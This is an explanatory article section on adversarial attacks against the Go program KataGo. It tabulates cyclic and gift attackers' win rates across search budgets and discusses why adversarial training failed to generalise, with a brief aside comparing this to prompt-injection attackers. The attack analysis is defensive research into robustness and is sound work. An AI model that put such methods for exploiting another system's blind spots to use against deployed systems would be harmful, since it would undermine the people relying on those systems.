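*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers lowered the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24% on 24 games from Wang and colleagues' attack. But the attacker in these games was trained against a different network, and KataGo's history suggests that an attacker retrained against the mixed network would do better.

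### What more search repaired

The table gives the attackers' win rates against different versions of KataGo and the transformer. The attackers always used 600 visits per move.

| Defender | Attacker | Attacker's training compute, as a share of defender's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no adversarial training | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
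| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Updated cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large-ring cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New, from an early attacker | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New, from the original attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
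| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

More search always helped KataGo, but by very different amounts. It cut the win rates of the two new attacks on the nine-round version from 81% and 91% to 4% and 5%. The gift attack also weakened with more search, since its consequences appear within a few moves. Against the strongest cyclic attackers, KataGo needed more extra search than it would have needed to beat a copy of itself.

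The search depends on the network's evaluations until it reaches the capture. The network may overrate every position in which the ring is still on the board, and further visits to those positions only average more of the same errors. The estimate can change once a line of play removes the ring, but getting that far can take a lot of search, because even three plausible moves per turn give 59,049 sequences of ten moves.

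Depth alone doesn't explain all the results, since the two attacks that failed at 4,096 visits also captured rings. Like those two, the ninth attacker trained against the final KataGo at no more than 512 visits, but it won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the amount of training and the starting point both matter, but neither explanation fully fits their results. A developer who had tried only the two failed attacks at 4,096 visits would have concluded that the nine-round version was safe, although the ninth attacker won more than half its games at that setting.

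The attackers that did well at 512 visits could win even when they searched less than KataGo. The gift attacker and the two new cyclic attackers won between 13% and 29% of games with no search, and between 55% and 91% with 64 visits, an eighth of KataGo's number.

### Why the defences did not generalise

People see the cyclic attacks as variations on one idea, and a player who can stop one can stop nearly all of them. The attackers changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the small group inside it. These details barely affect the correct reply, but KataGo had to learn many of them separately.

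According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an article on how people can use the attack, Wu's theory is that it succeeds because KataGo learned a way of counting liberties that works when a group's connections branch like a tree but fails when they form a loop. For example, a method that passes counts from stone to stone could go round a ring and count the same liberties again. Wu also suspected that convolutional layers encouraged the network to learn such a local method, but the transformer failed too, so these layers are unlikely to be the main cause.

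Tseng and colleagues instead suspect that self-play is the cause. KataGo's opponent in training is a copy that makes the same mistakes. If the network wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, neither side is likely to attack it, so the games seldom show that it can die. Adding known positions to the training corrects the network's estimates for those and similar positions. But rings can differ in many ways, and an attacker needs only one combination of features that the training missed.

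Wang and colleagues looked for the weakness inside the network. They compared its internal values on two positions that were identical except for a single stone that broke the ring in one of them. The values were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Adversarial training had changed the network in a similar way at the same channels. This suggests that the training affected how the network processes rings, even though the change did not cover every variant.

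There are other signs of partial progress. The updated attacker from 2023 built almost the same shape inside every ring, perhaps because the training had left it fewer options. Attackers also needed more compute to reach a given win rate than against the original KataGo. Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make exploiting KataGo take an impractical amount of compute.

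KataGo quickly learned to stop each fixed attack, so the main difficulty is finding enough different attacks. Once an attacker has found one ring that works, training does little to push it toward others, as with the prompt-injection attackers that settled on two templates. Tseng and colleagues propose using attacks that need less compute, including latent adversarial training, to produce more variety. They also suggest training a population of players with different strategies, or letting the defender keep learning while an attacker probes it.

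### KataGo since 2024

KataGo is still training. Its training site reports that volunteers have contributed more than 95 million games since 2020 and that self-play switched to a much larger network in April 2026. The project has also released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*.

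These improvements concern ordinary play. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against newly trained attackers, and the failure of Tseng and colleagues' transformer shows that the design alone does not remove the weakness. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu discusses circular groups as one of the things Go programs still struggle with.
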